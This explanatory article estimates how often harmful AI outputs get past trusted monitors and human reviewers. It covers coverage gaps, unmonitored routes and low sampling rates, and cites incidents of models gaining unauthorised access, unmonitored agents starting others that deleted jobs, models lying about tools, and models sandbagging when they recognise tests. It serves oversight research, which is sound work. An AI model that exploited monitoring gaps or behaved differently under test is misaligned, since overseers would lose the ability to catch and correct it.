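# Errors in estimating how often harmful AI outputs get past a trusted monitor

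## What is being estimated, and a worked example

Trusted monitoring uses a weaker AI model to help oversee a more capable one. The capable model writes code, runs experiments or answers questions. Its developer treats it as untrusted because some of its outputs could be deliberately harmful, such as a program with a hidden flaw or a safety test whose results the model has altered. The weaker model, which the developer judges unlikely to be deliberately harmful, is the trusted monitor. It reads the untrusted model's outputs and gives each one a suspicion score, with higher numbers for outputs that look more suspicious. People then examine the outputs with the highest scores.

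Such a system will let some harmful outputs through, and a developer who plans to rely on it has to estimate how many. The estimate comes mostly from tests, because real cases of deliberate harm by a model are presumably rare and successful ones may leave no trace. Tests differ from real use in many ways, some of which make the system look safer than it is and others less safe.

### Why a weaker model watches a stronger one

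A widely used model produces far more text than any staff can read. The developer could have a second copy of the untrusted model monitor the first. The copy would understand the work, but any reason to distrust the original applies to the copy too. A particularly weak model is easier to trust because, according to *Untrusted monitoring*, developers may be able to certify its alignment (roughly, its disposition to act as people intend) directly.

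A model too weak to plan a clever act of sabotage may also be too weak to recognise one, however trustworthy it is. The judgement that a model can be trusted could also be mistaken. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, list the monitoring of smarter untrusted systems by people and "relatively trusted weaker systems" as a problem that still needs research. They add that the alignment of the overseeing AI systems is itself unverified.

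Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already uses a similar arrangement. According to its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads much of what the newer model produces inside the company. One of the monitors built on Opus 4.6 flagged 1.2% of the traffic it covered. Further automated filtering reduces the flagged material to about 50 trajectories (full records of an AI agent's steps on a task) a week, which researchers read by hand. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that by the end of August 2026 the company had extended this monitoring to most other uses of its frontier agents by its staff.

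Anthropic's monitoring here happens after the fact. An output may already have had its effect by the time a researcher catches it, so catching it means finding out in time to undo the damage. Other systems could hold back a flagged output until a reviewer clears it. The arithmetic below applies to both kinds of monitoring, though catching an output late is less useful.

### What a safety case is

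An estimate of what gets through is useful mainly as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence document, Defence Standard 00-56. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the full definition, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and to concern a given application in a given operating environment. A monitor that is good enough for checking code inside one company may be far from good enough for an agent that handles payments, so a safety case for the first use does not show that the monitor is adequate for the second.

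UK AISI breaks a safety case into a precise claim of what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument linking the two. For trusted monitoring, the claim might be that fewer than one in five harmful outputs would get past the system. The evidence would be a test in which the monitor caught most of the harmful outputs that people had prepared for it. The argument then has to justify applying the test result to real use. Most of the difficulty is in this step, because even an accurate test result can be misleading about deployment.

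Casper and Mindermann observe that monitoring is often considered an essential component of safety cases for AI. There is much less agreement on how good it has to be. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. A developer whose estimate is 5% or 15% will therefore usually have no published limit to compare it with.

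### The path of one output

A harmful output from the untrusted model may never reach the monitor, perhaps because it came from a tool that the monitoring does not cover. If it reaches the monitor, the monitor gives it a suspicion score, and the system compares that score with a threshold the developer set in advance. If the score is at or below the threshold, the output goes through. If the score is above it, the system flags the output and sends it to a human reviewer, who either stops it or mistakes it for harmless and lets it through.

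For the system to stop a harmful output, then, the output must reach the monitor, the monitor must flag it and the reviewer must recognise it. Multiplying the probabilities of those steps gives the chance of a stop. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the slip rate, the fraction of harmful outputs that get past the whole system:

s = 1 − c(1 − m)r

- **c** is the monitored share, the fraction of the untrusted model's outputs that reach the monitor at all.
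- **m** is the miss rate, the fraction of harmful outputs reaching the monitor that it does not flag. The monitor flags the remaining 1 − m.
- **r** is the reviewer catch rate, the fraction of flagged harmful outputs that the reviewer recognises as harmful.

Each rate applies only to the outputs that the previous step passes on. The reviewer catch rate, for example, is the share of harmful outputs flagged by the monitor that reviewers then catch. A developer who tested reviewers on a general mixture of harmful outputs, including ones the monitor would have missed, would get a different number that doesn't belong in the formula.

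Similarly, c should strictly be the share of *harmful* outputs that reach the monitor. Using the share of all outputs assumes that harmful ones are no more likely than the rest to go unmonitored. Anthropic reasons along these lines when it judges that its incomplete coverage is probably closer to a fixed reduction in the monitor's recall than to a weakness the model would exploit. Recall is the fraction of harmful outputs that the monitor flags, or 1 − m. Under that assumption, covering half the traffic has the same effect as halving the recall, because c and 1 − m enter the formula only as a product.

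A harmful output gets through if either the monitor or the reviewer fails to catch it. The reviewer never sees what the monitor has missed, and no later step corrects a reviewer who clears a harmful output. The two stages are therefore not defence-in-depth, which Bengio and colleagues define as multiple independent safeguards, such that if one fails, others remain in place. The reviewer's role is to separate the harmful outputs the monitor flags from its false alarms. Without a reviewer, the developer would have to block every flagged output, including the harmless ones.

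The formula does not include the false-alarm rate, which is the fraction of harmless outputs that the monitor flags, but this rate limits how low the threshold can be set. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor miss fewer harmful outputs but flag more harmless ones, and eventually it flags more than reviewers have time to check. The share of outputs that people have time to review is the audit budget, and in practice it strongly influences where the threshold is set.

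### The example in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a developer's untrusted model produces 1,000,000 outputs a month, and an audit budget of 1% lets reviewers examine 10,000 of them. Almost all the outputs are harmless, so the developer sets the threshold at the suspicion score that 1% of ordinary traffic exceeds. The false-alarm rate is then also about 1%.

Ordinary traffic cannot supply the miss rate, because it contains few harmful outputs or none. The developer turns instead to testers, people who produce harmful outputs on purpose, and they prepare 200. The monitor scores all of them against the same threshold that it uses in deployment. It flags 190 and misses 10, so m = 10/200 = 0.05. Suppose also that every output reaches the monitor (c = 1) and that reviewers recognise nine in ten of the harmful outputs that the monitor sends them (r = 0.90). Then

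s = 1 − 1 × (1 − 0.05) × 0.90 = 1 − 0.855 = 0.145

or 14.5%. The same sum is easier to picture in whole outputs. Of 200 harmful outputs, 10 pass beneath the threshold. The reviewers receive the other 190, stop 171 and clear 19 by mistake. In all, 29 get through.

The slip rate is nearly three times the miss rate. A developer who advertised only that the monitor "catches 95%" would omit the larger source of error, since the reviewers' mistakes account for 19 of the 29 slips. Perfect reviewers would lower the slip rate to 5%, while a perfect monitor would lower it only to 10%. Reviewers could plausibly miss one in ten harmful outputs, even though their whole task is to look for harm, because almost everything they review is harmless. If the untrusted model produces five harmful outputs in a month, the reviewers will see four or five of them scattered among some 10,000 flagged outputs.

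### How many attempts

The slip rate is a rate per harmful output, but developers usually worry about an event, such as one flawed program reaching important systems. The chance of that event depends on how often the model tries. If the model makes n attempts, and each has the same independent chance s of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For five attempts in the example, this is 1 − 0.855⁵, or about 54%. Independence is a strong assumption, since attempts of the same kind may well succeed or fail together, but it is adequate for a first estimate.

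| Harmful outputs attempted | Chance that at least one gets through | Chance that the system stops at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 97.9% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 79.1% | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 95.6% | over 99.99% |

Over five attempts, the same system will more likely than not let at least one through, but it is also almost certain to catch at least one. Developers can build an argument on that near-certain catch. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that summarises Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, makes an argument of this kind. A model set on causing harm would probably try several times, many of the attempts would land where the company monitors, the company would probably detect at least one, and it would then probably mitigate the harm. The first step is n, the second is close to c, and the third corresponds to (1 − m)r.

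The right-hand column should reassure a developer only if the harm can be undone. According to the post, Anthropic applies the chain to reversible threats from internal use and makes a separate argument about irreversible ones, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. If one successful attempt does lasting damage, catching the other four does not undo it, so 54% is the relevant figure.

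The five attempts are an assumption, and it is hard to see how a developer could instead measure how often a deliberately harmful model would act. If the model in use is not deliberately harmful, its traffic contains no attempts to count, and even a harmful model may act so rarely that a sample of its ordinary work contains none. Anthropic regards real use inside the company as highly applicable evidence about the main risks it considers, with good reason, since a model doing real work is not in a test that it could recognise. But the company concedes that such use may be less varied and less adversarial than its other tests, and so may not bring out behaviour that emerges only in strange, extreme or novel situations. It also points out that for some kinds of harm, such as undermining important research, most of the damage may come from acting on rare opportunities. A model that waited for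 such an opportunity could go months without attempting anything harmful.

Another weakness of the record is that it contains only what the system caught. Suppose the reviewers find nothing in a month. If the slip rate is 14.5%, five attempts would all escape in only about one in 15,600 such months, so the empty record is strong evidence that the model made fewer than five. At a slip rate of 90%, all five would escape 59% of the time, and the same record is very weak evidence. Estimating the number of attempts from the catches therefore requires already knowing the slip rate. It is more defensible to choose n by argument, state it openly, and show how the result changes with other choices.

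### Random error and bias

The 5% miss rate comes from one test, and it can be wrong for two different reasons. The first is random error. If the testers had prepared another 200 harmful outputs in exactly the same way, the monitor might have missed 7 or 14 of them, because the outputs themselves would have been different. For a miss rate m and a test of N outputs, the typical size of this error is the square root of m(1 − m)/N, which here is about 1.5 percentage points. Statisticians often express it as a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. Halving the error takes four times as many outputs.

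Bias is an error that pushes every repetition of the test in the same direction. Suppose the monitor would miss 10% of the untrusted model's own outputs but only 5% of the testers' outputs, which are easier to spot. A test with 200 of the testers' outputs will give an estimate near 5%, and a test with 20,000 will give one even nearer to 5%. The usual way to combine bias and random error is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a total error of about 5.2 percentage points for the small test and 5.0 for the large one. The large test uses a hundred times as many outputs but reduces the total error by only about 0.2 points, and it gives a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong number.

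Anthropic's April figures give some idea of how much a measured miss rate can depend on the test set. The monitor that flagged 1.2% of ordinary traffic also flagged 96% of a set of test conversations selected for stealthiness and 72% of a set of synthetic pieces of model reasoning, so it missed 4% and 28%. The first rate is per conversation and the second is per response, and a conversation may give a monitor several chances to flag something. The company also found that the monitor sometimes failed to react when a model considered a harmful action in its reasoning and then rejected it. Collecting more items of either kind would make each estimate more precise but would not close the gap between them. Someone still has to decide which set, if either, resembles the harmful outputs that a model would produce in real use.

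For a developer, the direction of a bias matters as much as its size. An optimistic error makes the system look safer than it is, and a pessimistic error makes it look less safe. An optimistic error puts c or r too high in the formula, or m too low. Test outputs that are too easy to spot produce this kind of error. A pessimistic error can arise when some of the testers' "harmful" outputs would have done no harm, because the monitor correctly gives them low scores and the test counts them as misses. Random error can go in either direction, and nobody can tell which from a single test.

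Optimistic and pessimistic errors differ in how much harm they do. An optimistic error can lead a developer to deploy a model it should have held back. A pessimistic error leads it to hire reviewers it does not need or to withhold a useful model. Because pessimistic errors seem less serious, a developer may leave known ones in place as a safety margin against optimistic errors. That is reasonable if someone has estimated the size of both. Otherwise the margin is a guess, and a better test can eliminate it by removing the pessimistic error but not the optimistic one.

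### The steps of an estimate

To get a reliable estimate of the slip rate, a developer has to take roughly the following steps, any of which can introduce errors.

1. Establish which of the untrusted model's outputs the monitor sees. This fixes c.
2. Assemble harmful outputs for a test, and check how closely they and their setting resemble deployment.
3. Make sure that the test brings out everything the untrusted model is able to do, an effort known as elicitation.
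4. Have a grader, who may be a person or another model, decide which test outputs were in fact harmful, and measure how often reviewers recognise harm when they see it. The grader's decisions affect m, and the measurement of the reviewers gives r.
5. Set the threshold, count the misses, and work out how much random error the count carries, especially for events too rare to turn up in the test.
6. Before multiplying the rates together, find out whether the untrusted model, the monitor and the reviewer tend to fail on the same outputs.
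7. Correct the estimate for the errors found along the way, and place it in a safety case.
8. Decide which claims about safety, and which uses of the model, the resulting figure can support.

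## Which outputs the monitor sees

The worked example set c = 1, which assumes that the monitor sees every output of the untrusted model. Few developers can be sure of that. A widely used model produces outputs through many routes, including chat windows, the API, coding agents on employees' machines, overnight jobs, test environments, contractors' platforms, and agents started by other agents. Someone has to connect the monitor to each one. A route without the monitor works just as well for its users, so they have no reason to complain.

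The miss rate cannot reveal such a gap. The developer measured it by giving the monitor 200 harmful outputs, so it describes only what happens to outputs that the monitor receives. If 5% of outputs travel by an unmonitored route, the miss rate stays at 5% and the slip rate rises:

s = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.05) × 0.90 ≈ 0.188

The share of harmful outputs that get past the monitor rises from 14.5% to 18.8%, or from 29 to about 38 out of 200. Since c, the fraction of harmful outputs the monitor sees, cannot exceed 1, any error from assuming full coverage makes the estimated share too low.

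Even the 18.8% figure depends on the assumption that harmful outputs are equally common on every route. If they are three times as common on the unmonitored route as elsewhere, that route carries 5% of the traffic but 13.6% of the harmful outputs. The formula should then use c = 0.864, which gives a slip rate of 26.2%.

It also matters whether the missing 5% is scattered or all in one place. If the system skips one output in twenty at random, five harmful attempts will all escape about once in 4,300 cases. If the monitor instead covers everything except one route with 5% of the traffic, and the model makes all five attempts in one job on one route, all five will escape about one time in twenty. The slip rate per output is 18.8% in both cases, but an argument that the developer will catch at least one attempt is far weaker in the second.

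### The human-feedback platforms

The clearest published example of a missing route is in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The company runs classifiers, automated filters that read conversations and block those in which a model would help someone build a biological weapon. The first models protected this way came out in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where people working through outside vendors talk with models and rate their answers.

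About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them, and many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. Most of the 50,000 could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

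The cause was one setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Reviewers would have seen no alerts from these platforms, whether or not users had asked about anything dangerous.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could prompt a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every human turn from the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve harmless or harmful ends. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap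 raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it depends on how much harmful content Sonnet 5 missed.

These were misuse classifiers, which look for people seeking dangerous help from a model. A trusted monitor looks for harm by the model itself, and nothing in this case suggests that Claude set out to do harm. The lesson still applies to trusted monitors because the measured accuracy of either kind of system covers only what it reads. Anthropic could have tested its classifiers every week for those eleven months and obtained excellent results, even though they read none of the conversations on this route (c was zero).

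The gap also affected the company's published risk assessment. In February, while the classifiers were still off, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed real-time classifier guards among its protections and rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised the rating to low. The report's list of routes was incomplete, and no test of the classifiers would have revealed this.

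Finding one such gap is also evidence that there may be others. Anthropic itself infers "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A developer that finds and closes one gap should therefore not set c back to 1.

### How much traffic developers monitor

For the monitoring of its own staff's AI agents, Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures. In February, according to the newsletter Savvymonk, automated monitoring covered at least 10% of most employees' prompts to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic had not tested the whole monitoring system from end to end. By August it was using two monitors with different sampling rates for different kinds of traffic, which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content, sets out in a table. In simplified form:

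| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended thinking (reasoning written out before the answer) from common agent software | Response only | All |
| Other responses with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
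| All other traffic | Prompt and response | 0.02%, not consistently |

These rows do not add up to a single value of c. They overlap, because the monitor that reads prompts also examines everything the other one flags. "All" in the first row applies only to most internal users, according to the passages quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Roughly half the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in agent traffic reach the prompt-reading monitor at some point, but the share of actions or jobs may be different.

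Anthropic also leaves some non-coding uses out of this monitoring, although it logs most of them. thezvi thinks the company skips steps in which the model uses no tools, on the theory that they cannot be dangerous. If the theory is right, those outputs don't belong in the denominator, and including them would make c too low, a pessimistic error. But the model may plan in such a step, or give advice that a person then acts on. thezvi argues that a developer should never leave any zone completely unmonitored, even if it can think of nothing that could go wrong there. Monitoring a small random sample of the excluded traffic would test the theory with little extra work, and the 0.02% in the last row may partly be such a sample.

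A low sampling rate is less of a problem for measuring common behavior than for finding rare harmful outputs. In the worked example, the monitor reads 0.2% of a month's million outputs. That gives it 2,000 outputs, enough to estimate how often the model does something common. But if only five of the million are harmful, the sample has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. The monitor is more likely to see part of a long episode. If an agent makes 1,000 calls, each sampled separately at 0.2%, there is an 86% chance that the monitor reads at least one, though that call may look harmless on its own.

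Surfaces sampled at low rates are not necessarily safe. According to rud.is, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk happened on the surface sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic also concedes that a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. Both points are reasons not to assume that harmful outputs are spread across surfaces in proportion to traffic.

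Researchers still read the roughly 50 trajectories a week that remain after a second stage of automated filtering. According to thezvi, this stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but it also discarded most of the true positives in two of the company's evaluations. Reviewers never see a harmful output that the filter discards, so the developer has to count it as a miss or add another factor to the formula. If such a filter kept half the harmful outputs that the monitor flagged in the worked example, the slip rate at c = 0.95 would be 59.4%.

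OpenAI reported a much higher figure in 2026, saying that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. Its monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models, so this is not trusted monitoring in the strict sense, although older models also check the traffic. The 99.9% is a share of coding traffic only, so a developer who needed c for all the model's outputs could not use it without knowing how much other traffic there was.

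Outsiders have few ways to check such figures. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's own report in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes regularly publishing a measure of how well it oversees its agents' actions, and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. That access would matter more than the published number because evaluators could look for traffic missing from the denominator.

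### Before or after the output takes effect

Most of the monitoring in these figures happens after the model has acted. OpenAI sends its more serious cases to people within 30 minutes, but an agent can delete files or send them elsewhere in seconds. Anthropic treats asynchronous monitoring separately from what it calls blocking interventions, which include sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that can stop an action before it happens.

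A slip rate meant to describe prevention should count an output as stopped only if the system stopped it in time. Suppose that 95% of outputs in the worked example reach the monitor, but that the system holds back only 20% of all outputs until the monitor, and if necessary a reviewer, has cleared them. The rest take effect at once. With harmful outputs spread evenly, the share that the system never catches is still 18.8%, but the share that it fails to prevent is

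1 − 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.829

or 82.9%. A developer who reported 18.8% as the share of harmful outputs that get through would be making a very large optimistic error. It should report both numbers and say which kinds of harm each applies to.

Late detection is still useful because it warns people that the model is dangerous before its next attempt. But longer delays reduce this benefit, and some delays have been long. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after someone misconfigured an outside company's test environment and left it connected to the internet. The earliest, in April, went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after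 OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

The transcripts had been kept, but nobody had reviewed them for this kind of behaviour. Logs make a later investigation possible, but an output cannot be flagged until a monitor scores it. A developer that counts logged outputs as monitored will therefore overstate c.

Another case in Anthropic's August report involved an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led that agent to start others without the usual permission checks, and these also ran unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how people found out. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but rud.is notes that the company has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that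 would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of such clusters. An agent that had altered a result instead of deleting other people's work might have gone unnoticed.

### Measuring the monitored share

To measure c, a developer needs a count of outputs from a source other than the monitoring system. Billing or compute records can provide this count because they track everything the servers generate, monitored or not. If they show 1,000,000 outputs in a month and the monitor has logged scores for 950,000, c is 0.95. The developer should compare the counts separately for each route, since c can be 0.95 overall even if the monitor scores no outputs from a small route.

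The two counts must not depend on the same setting. On the human-feedback platforms, the number of flags the classifiers recorded would have matched the number of cases in the review queue, because both were zero. Comparing the number of exchanges generated with the number classified would have revealed the gap on the first day. Compute records miss anything that runs on machines the developer does not meter.

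As a second check, the developer can send test items down every route and see whether each one reaches a reviewer. The items can be harmless text that the monitor reliably scores above the threshold. Unlike a comparison of counts, this also tests the filters and logging along the way. On a route where the monitor should read everything, one item is enough to reveal that there is no monitor. Detecting partial losses takes more items. A developer needs 59 to have a 95% chance of noticing that a route drops 5% of its outputs at random. The results should be left out of the miss rate, because the developer chose these items for being easy to flag.

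Both checks need repeating after each configuration change, such as a new model version, a new agent tool, a different vendor or a revised permission. They also need repeating on a schedule, since staff can move to a less monitored tool without anyone changing a setting. Comparing each month's coverage with the month before is not enough, because a gap that was there from the start produces no change. The gap on the human-feedback platforms had existed since Anthropic first deployed the safeguards. A chart that included that route would have shown zero coverage for all eleven months, and a chart that left it out would not have shown the gap at all.

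## Whether the test resembles deployment

Unlike c, the miss rate m has to come from a test. The 5% in the worked example applies in deployment only if the monitor would find the untrusted model's own harmful outputs about as easy to flag as the testers' 200 harmful outputs. The developer usually has no harmful outputs from the model itself to compare with the testers', but it can compare the tasks, tools and surroundings in the test with those in real use.

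### Tasks, tools and surroundings

Suppose that 180 of the testers' outputs were short code changes and 20 were long agent jobs. The monitor missed 4 of the code changes (2.2%) and 6 of the jobs (30%), which makes 10 in all. If half of the harmful outputs in deployment would come from long jobs, then

m = 0.5 × 0.022 + 0.5 × 0.30 ≈ 0.161

With c = 0.95 and r = 0.90, the slip rate goes from 18.8% to 28.3%, although nobody has miscounted anything.

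Statisticians call this reweighting post-stratification. It works if the testers have covered every kind of task and know how common each kind is in deployment, but they cannot know this for harmful outputs. They could use the mix of ordinary work instead, but that again assumes that harm is spread across kinds of task in proportion to traffic. Twenty jobs are also too few to estimate the 30% precisely, and random error alone could easily move the corrected miss rate by 5 percentage points.

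Longer tasks can raise or lower the miss rate. A long job can hide one harmful step among hundreds of harmless ones, but it also gives the monitor more steps to flag. A test of short tasks cannot reveal problems that appear only in long ones. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks produced failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and the company paused access. OpenAI concluded that a test should match the mix and length of real jobs, and it built new tests from the incidents.

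The measured miss rate depends heavily on what the monitor can read. If testers show it a whole program but it receives only the changed lines in deployment, the measured rate will be too low. The rate will be too high if testers show it isolated outputs but the deployed monitor can also read the user's request. For example, a change to the password system looks odd when the user only asked for a spelling fix, but the monitor doesn't have that clue if it is tested without the request.

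Differences between the test environment and deployment mostly lead testers to underestimate how often harmful outputs get past the monitor. Testers tend to place each harmful act in a small, tidy environment, such as a folder with four files and one password worth stealing. Harm is harder to spot in real projects, which have thousands of files, half-finished changes and strange requests that turn out to have good reasons. Ordinary traffic also changes over time, so the threshold that flagged 1% of last month's outputs may flag more or less of this month's.

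### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by building the test from deployment data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They did not test a monitor, but their study is relevant because they could compare each forecast with what happened afterwards.

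The team took real conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply to what remained (the conversation prefix). Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged became the forecast. After release, the team ran the same graders on the new model's real replies.

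Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven covered disallowed or harmful content, such as hateful text or help with violent crime, and most of the others were ways of misleading the user, such as inventing a tool's results. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The main study left out business accounts, the API, OpenAI's coding agent and any conversation with an attached file, so it excluded much of the work that a developer would most want to monitor.

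The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a fair but imperfect test. The team registered a first set before the release, then improved its simulation and registered a second set on April 20, 2026, a day before anyone looked at the outcomes. It made the forecasts for earlier releases in hindsight.

### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For safety purposes, this makes the forecasts look better than they are. The observed rates ranged from under 1 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, and a log-scale correlation mainly measures whether the forecasts are in the right order and the right distances apart. A method that forecast exactly half of every true rate would have a correlation of 1 but underestimate every rate. The typical size of the error is more useful. OpenAI's *Predicting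 model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a true rate of 10 would typically be about 15 or 6.7.

Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were excellent and one was very bad. All rates here are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
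| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation estimated its rate at 1.7, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation also predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose. Assuming GPT-5.2's rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

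The errors in the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also mostly optimistic, including all the large ones. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low and seven were too high. Five of the 12 were too low by more than a factor of two, while none of the seven was too high by more than a factor of about 1.5.

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

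The other comparison was with a baseline that assumes each new model has the same rates as the one before. The simulation had a lower error score than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so there was no evidence of improvement (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis looked more favourable (p = 0.20), but it used a miscopied rate for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7.

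Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories that moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in three of the other nine. This is a reasonable defence of the simulation, since large changes matter most for a decision to release. But a developer learns which categories have moved only after release, too late to choose between the methods.

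### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for example in what a search tool returns. It can also go wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model than they brought to the old one. To separate these causes, the team waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Let F be the original forecast, made with GPT-5.2's conversations, S the simulated rate with GPT-5.4's conversations, and P the rate in real use. Then

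F/P = (F/S) × (S/P)

F and S use the same model and the same simulated environment, so F/S measures the effect of the shift in conversations. S and P use the same model and the same kind of conversation, so S/P measures the effect of the mismatch in environment.

The errors from the environment and the older conversations can cancel. If the environment halves the rate (S/P = 0.5) and the older conversations raise it by 80% (F/S = 1.8), the forecast is 0.9 of the true rate. A developer who looked only at the total would see a 10% error and trust a simulation with two serious faults. The next release might have only one of those faults, which would make the forecast much less accurate.

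Differences between the test environment and deployment were the main source of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that if the two had matched perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they generated the simulated replies with different software from the system that serves users, an ordinary engineering problem that they have since addressed.

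They also found that the rate of a behaviour often varied more while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next. This suggests taking prefixes from the most recent weeks. However, OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions while they were in use, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

### Agents and public conversations

Simulating a chat requires only the text so far, but an agent's next step can depend on hundreds of tool calls and on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would make the test realistic, but could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

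Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding jobs that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4. The imitator had access to the record of the original job, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past tool responses, and a read-only connection to network services. The record also let it reproduce failures such as a dropped connection. The team notes that unexpected tool failures often cause misaligned behaviour, so a test in which every tool works may be too reassuring.

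In a test of realism, a judge built on GPT-5.4 saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the model writing the simulation had no extra material, and 49.5% of the time when that model had all the extra material. Guessing would produce an error rate of 50%. However, the model writing the simulation was also GPT-5.4, and a more capable untrusted model might notice differences that this judge did not.

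Outside researchers have no access to a developer's traffic, so the same team tried WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three newer models. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Using WildChat, the team correctly predicted which of two models would do worse 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, present such data as a way for governments and independent researchers to test models under realistic conditions. The data could give an outsider a rough idea of how common a behaviour is in chats, but the team did not check whether public data work as well for agents.

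### Evaluation awareness

The untrusted model may notice differences between a test and deployment, and may behave differently if it recognises the test. The ability or tendency to recognise tests is known as evaluation awareness. How far it distorts a miss rate depends on where the harmful outputs came from. If testers wrote all 200 by hand, the model's awareness cannot affect m. If testers told the model to write them, or staged a situation and waited for it to misbehave, a model that recognised the test might hold back or deliberately do a poor job. The harmful outputs would then be easier for the monitor to catch than those in deployment, and the developer would also underestimate how often the model attempts harm.

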